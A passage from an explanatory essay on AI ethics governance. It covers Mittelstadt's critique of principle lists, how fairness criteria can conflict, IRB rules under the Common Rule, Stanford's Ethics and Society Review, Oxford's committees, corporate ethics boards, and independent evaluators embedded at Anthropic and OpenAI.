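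### Mittelstadt's case against the medical model

Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the AI lists' resemblance to medical ethics gave them more credibility than they deserved. He argued that AI development lacked medicine's common aim, long-standing professional norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

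Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders. Doctors can also draw on centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor. Developers come from many disciplines and may never see how their decisions affect people.

The objection about common aims applies less to the Belmont Report than to medical ethics in general. The commissioners distinguished medical practice, which is meant to help the patient, from research, which is meant to produce knowledge. A researcher and a subject may therefore want different things, much as a company and its users may. The research system did not depend on a shared aim because researchers had to submit their plans to a committee. If AI developers had to answer to a similar body, the lack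 of a common aim would matter less.

Some defenders of principles have replied that Mittelstadt overlooks how principles affect professional culture. Doctors used to assume that they knew best, and the principle of autonomy helped change that. A doctor who believes in autonomy will try to make sure that a patient understands the treatment, while one who doesn't may only get a signed consent form. On this view, principles make people more willing to follow binding rules.

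That is plausible, but a list of principles does not create a culture. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. The defenders can accept this finding, since they also want enforceable rules, but it counts against companies that publish principles and do nothing more.

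Methods for applying principles have begun to appear. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) set out one for defence in *From AI ethics principles to practices*. Mittelstadt, however, had asked for methods with a record of working in real development, and that record takes longer to build.

### What "fairness" leaves open

Mittelstadt was especially worried about words like "fairness" that people can sincerely interpret in conflicting ways. Suppose an employer uses software to choose from two groups of applicants, 100 each, with 50 qualified people in the first group and 30 in the second. If the software selects exactly the qualified people, it takes 50% of the first group and 30% of the second.

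That looks fair to someone who thinks that equally qualified people should have the same chance. It looks unfair to someone who thinks that both groups should be selected at the same rate. But the software can equalise the rates only by rejecting qualified people or accepting unqualified ones:

| Selection rate for both groups | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|
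| 30% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | 20 |

At a common rate of *r* per cent, where *r* is between 30 and 50, the software rejects 50 − *r* qualified people from the first group and accepts *r* − 30 unqualified people from the second, which always adds up to 20. Outside that range, the total is higher.

Two people who believe in fairness can disagree about whether those 20 mistakes are worth making and who should bear them. The Belmont Report would not settle their disagreement, because it lists five accepted ways to distribute benefits and burdens: equally, or according to need, effort, contribution to society or merit. Distributing by merit favours selecting exactly the qualified people, while distributing equally may favour selecting both groups at equal rates. The commissioners also recognised that biases in the wider society can make selection unjust even when each researcher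 acts fairly. An employer might similarly wonder why fewer people in the second group were qualified.

The commissioners did not choose among the five formulas, but they gave some guidance on the narrower question of whom to select as research subjects. They said researchers should turn to adults before children, and should generally ask less burdened groups to accept risks before people in institutions. AI developers would need comparable guidance for hiring, lending and policing separately. Agreement that AI should be fair does not justify any particular selection rate, and Mittelstadt points out that each rule would need its own justification.

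### Accountability and the new state laws

In 2019 software engineers in most countries needed no licence, so those expelled from a professional association for breaking its code could carry on working. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. He also wanted AI ethics to focus less on individual engineers' conduct and more on the companies that employ them.

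California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws put duties on companies, as Mittelstadt recommended, and partly close the gap in accountability. But they do not make AI development a licensed profession or require developers to put the interests of those they serve first, as doctors must.

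They also apply to only a few companies. A small firm that sells hiring software would normally fall outside them, and would still have to decide what counts as a fair selection rate or leave that decision to its customers.

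## Review boards for AI research and AI companies

A company that sells hiring software can decide for itself what counts as fair, but researchers who use federal money to study people need an institutional review board (IRB) to approve their plans first.

### How an IRB reviews a study

A researcher starts an IRB review by submitting a protocol. The protocol sets out the study's design, the procedures participants will follow and any materials they will see, according to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), which compares IRBs with a newer kind of board at Stanford University. The IRB also checks what the researcher plans to tell people when asking for their consent.

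HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution, personally or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite outside experts, for instance in machine learning, but they cannot vote.

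To approve a study, the members must find that its risks are as low as sound design allows, and reasonable given the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge it may produce. Researchers must select subjects equitably, protect their privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the data to keep them safe. They must also obtain and document informed consent unless the rules excuse them.

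A majority of the board members present must approve a study. The board can also require changes or refuse approval. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. For some low-risk studies, the chair or an experienced member can approve the work alone, but only the full board can reject a study. The institution's own officials may block a study the board has approved, but may not approve one it has refused. After a study begins, researchers need the board's agreement before they change the plan, except to remove an immediate hazard.

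Bernstein and colleagues write that boards rarely reject a protocol outright. Boards more often send it back with comments, so the power to refuse probably matters mainly because it gives researchers a reason to make the changes the board asks for.

### What the Common Rule leaves out

The rule covers only research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so it usually does not cover AI research that a company funds itself. It also excludes authorised operations in support of defence, intelligence and homeland security, which it does not count as research.

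Covered research must also involve a "human subject". This is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing them, or that something they provided for a specific purpose, such as a medical record, would not become public. It is identifiable if the researcher can easily tell whose it is.

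The rule also limits which harms boards consider. HHS tells them that when they weigh risks, they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since a local committee could otherwise block a lot of legitimate work because of where the findings might lead. But many of the worries about AI concern such long-range effects.

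If a company uses its own money to train a language model on millions of public web posts, the Common Rule does not apply, so there is no need to consider the other tests.

Suppose a university lab does the same thing with a federal grant. If the lab wants to publish general findings about how to train models, the project is probably research. But it probably has no human subjects, because the lab never contacts the people who wrote the posts, and people who post publicly can hardly expect their words to stay private. Even if some posts counted as identifiable private information, the rule exempts research that reuses such information when it is publicly available.

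If a lab trains its model on private messages with the senders' names attached, the senders are human subjects, and the lab would need a review board's approval unless an exemption applied. The board could ask how the lab will keep the messages secure and whether the senders agreed to their use. But it could not treat the chance that somebody will use the finished model to produce propaganda as a reason against the project.

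The lab might avoid full review by removing the names. The Common Rule exempts research on existing private information if the researcher records it so that nobody can readily identify the people, and does not contact or re-identify them. In 2024 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees these rules, held a workshop on AI. Its summary, *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), records a warning from Benjamin Silverman, senior IRB chair at the Mass General Brigham hospital group, that removing identifiers may now give a false sense of security because AI can match apparently unconnected datasets and pick out an individual. Federal agencies could respond without a new law, since the rule already requires them to reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years.

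Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, suspected that IRBs also apply the current rule inconsistently when researchers remove the identifiers from records and feed the rest to an AI tool. These researchers might argue that their study is not "about" anyone.

Even when AI researchers clearly study people, their papers often don't mention ethical review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to check every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, over two to three years. Roughly 9% had collected new data from people. About a quarter of those reported independent ethical review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI). Some of the other researchers may have had approval without reporting it, although reporting it is standard practice in psychology.

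McKee, a scientist at Google DeepMind, also points to a dispute over the people AI developers pay online to label training data. The Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes these workers from human subjects in its checklist for authors. McKee would rather count them as human subjects, partly because some have to read or view disturbing material.

### Research, practice and products

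The Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", a phrase the National Commission coined. In *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), who were both at the Kennedy Institute, examined the Commission's transcripts and drafts to find out how it had separated research from ordinary medical practice.

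Congress had asked the Commission to examine the boundary between research and practice partly because of a loophole. Jay Katz of Yale testified at Edward Kennedy's hearings in 1973 that people increasingly labelled studies as therapy, which put them outside the existing guidelines. Two years later Robert Levine advised the commissioners that it was impossible to divide everything health professionals do into research and practice. In February 1976 they decided to make the division despite his advice. Practice, "for the most part", is meant solely to help an individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success. Any activity with an element of research should go to review.

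The commissioners did not conclude that medical practice was safe. Stephen Toulmin suspected that Congress had wrongly assumed research to be riskier than practice, and he and others thought some innovative treatments might be more dangerous than a well-designed study. Early drafts of the Belmont Report would have required the committees that review medical practice to appraise poorly tested techniques already in use. The commissioners cut this passage, although a limited version survived in their report on federal health services.

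Beauchamp and Saghai conclude that the Commission leaned towards stronger oversight of practice and held back largely for political reasons. Its legal authority covered only research. One commissioner, Robert Cooke, thought a wider remit would have caused such a fuss in Congress and organised medicine that "this Commission never would have been born".

Beauchamp and Saghai do not discuss AI, so the application to AI products here is an inference. Suppose a company gives half of its chatbot's users a more affectionate version and measures how much longer they keep talking. This is an experiment on people, even if the company calls it product improvement. If the company hopes to learn something general about what keeps users talking, the experiment would need review under the Belmont Report's test. It also falls outside what the commissioners meant by practice, because the company did not design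 the affectionate version solely for the user's good.

The Common Rule would still not cover a test that the company paid for itself. Extending it to those tests would also cover trivial ones, such as comparing two colours for a button, so reviewers would need a quick way to let them through. The present rule exempts brief, harmless interventions, but only if the adults involved agree beforehand, and people who use an app seldom know that they are in a test. AI companies would probably resist this extension, much as Cooke expected doctors to resist oversight of their practice.

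IRBs may not be the right bodies for this work. Beauchamp complained in his 2004 interview that people were pushing too many problems onto IRBs. The boards were expected to review conflicts of interest and scientific quality as well as ethics, and he found the limits of their role confusing.

Twenty years later, speakers at the workshop had the same worry about AI. Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, warned of "mission creep" for overburdened boards that probably would not understand the issues. Michael Pencina, the chief data scientist at Duke University's health system, wanted IRBs to go beyond their normal role and work with AI developers, but was unsure how to define the scope. Silverman thought IRBs certainly had a role but could not do the job alone.

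### A second board at Stanford

Stanford assigned the questions that IRBs leave out to a separate board, the Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who win money from the university's institute for human-centred AI cannot receive it until they have completed the review. IRBs began in a similar way, as a condition of federal grants, which makes their origin a better precedent for the Stanford board than the one its designers give. Bernstein and colleagues write that the IRB arose from the Belmont Report in 1979, but the committees existed before the report.

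Applicants write a short statement about the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also state the principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added this second requirement after early applicants named possible harms and then argued that they were unlikely. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal, and the whole panel meets to discuss the difficult ones.

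In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The panel asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every proposal.

One of the large projects was an AI tutor. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those most likely to stay and neglect those likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The researchers promised to test the tutor on diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity. The panel also asked whether schools might use the tutor to replace teachers, so the researchers agreed to design it for use with a teacher in the room.

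The panel won a smaller concession from a team that wanted to detect stress at work. Oppressive employers could use such a device to monitor their staff, but the team's first reply addressed only data protection, not what might happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel then accepted the researchers' promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. These explanations may influence other engineers, but they would hardly restrain an employer who bought a similar device without those features.

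Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, though some only if they had to, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a specific change. One team had reorganised its main research question around privacy.

These figures show that the review was tolerable and prompted some thought, but they are weaker evidence that it reduced harm. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because of the review, so they were probably keener on ethics than most. The panel included no members of the communities that the projects might affect. The perfect approval record could mean either that researchers fixed the problems or that the panel was too easy to satisfy, and at least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects.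 The panel could only have recommended a veto, because the funding programme made the final decision.

*Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drew on five years of running the review to urge the National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of research, to promote similar reflection in its own grants. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* still asked applicants for a one-page statement.

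### Oxford adapts its committees

The University of Oxford decided to adapt the committees it already had. It began reviewing their handling of AI in 2023 and held a workshop for researchers and committee members in March 2024. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethics Review of AI research* that participants generally agreed the established principles and procedures still worked. They complained mostly about speed and proportion. A team might want to switch to a better AI technique between getting approval and starting work, and some feared that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk, even one that used it only to turn findings into art.

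By December 2025, Oxford was setting up a register of AI studies and a panel of specialists to advise its committees. It was also monitoring applications to see whether a "rolling review" would suit projects that change a lot as they proceed. For these projects, it would replace approving a fixed plan and then handling amendments one at a time.

The workshop could not settle how a committee should judge a project's energy use or its wider effects on society. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders, among others, may be better placed to consider these effects, roughly as happens at Stanford. Both universities, however, oversee academics who already expect to ask permission, while companies can release a model to millions of people without asking anyone.

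### Committees inside companies

Biotechnology companies tried ethics committees before AI companies did. Most biotechnology companies preferred to consult individual bioethicists, but Brian and Cook-Deegan name Advanced Cell Technology and SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, among the few with standing committees. These committees often copied government commissions. Some mainly discussed different points of view, while others wrote position papers and gave company researchers concrete guidance. Both approaches were advisory, and Brian and Cook-Deegan do not think either was obviously better.

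Microsoft's research division has run an ethics review programme since 2013. It covers effects on communities and societies as well as individual subjects, and Bernstein and colleagues used it as a model for Stanford's board. They suggest that a company could gain the same leverage that a funder has through a grant by requiring review before a project can hire interns or staff. The idea is promising because it would make review hard to skip, although the managers who set the requirement could also waive it.

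The police supplier Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine members publicly resigned, and the company paused the project. The board was fairly independent and knew about the drones early enough to vote on them, but management was free to ignore the vote, whereas university officials cannot override an IRB's refusal to approve a study.

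Duke's health system has a committee with much better access to what it oversees. The committee reviews, at several stages, every algorithm that could affect patient care. It gives most attention to algorithms derived from data and least to those that follow an established standard of care. Duke also publishes a list of the AI it uses on patients. The committee is less independent than Axon's board, since Pencina, its co-chair, is also the health system's chief data scientist. But it examines tools already in use, which is close to what the National Commission wanted medical committees to do in a passage it cut from the Belmont Report.

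### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two leading AI developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

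OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. On paper, METR's staff have somewhat more freedom at Anthropic, but OpenAI has let in a wider range of organisations.

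These evaluators have almost the opposite strengths to an IRB. An IRB can stop a study, but it relies heavily on what the researcher chooses to put in the protocol. The evaluators, who have an employee's access, can find things that the company did not think to mention or preferred to leave out. But they can respond mainly by publishing, which helps only if somebody with power over the company reads the report and acts on it.

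Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners describes METR's access well, but its authority less well. Bank examiners work for regulators who can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank must let the examiners in. METR is at Anthropic by agreement with the company.
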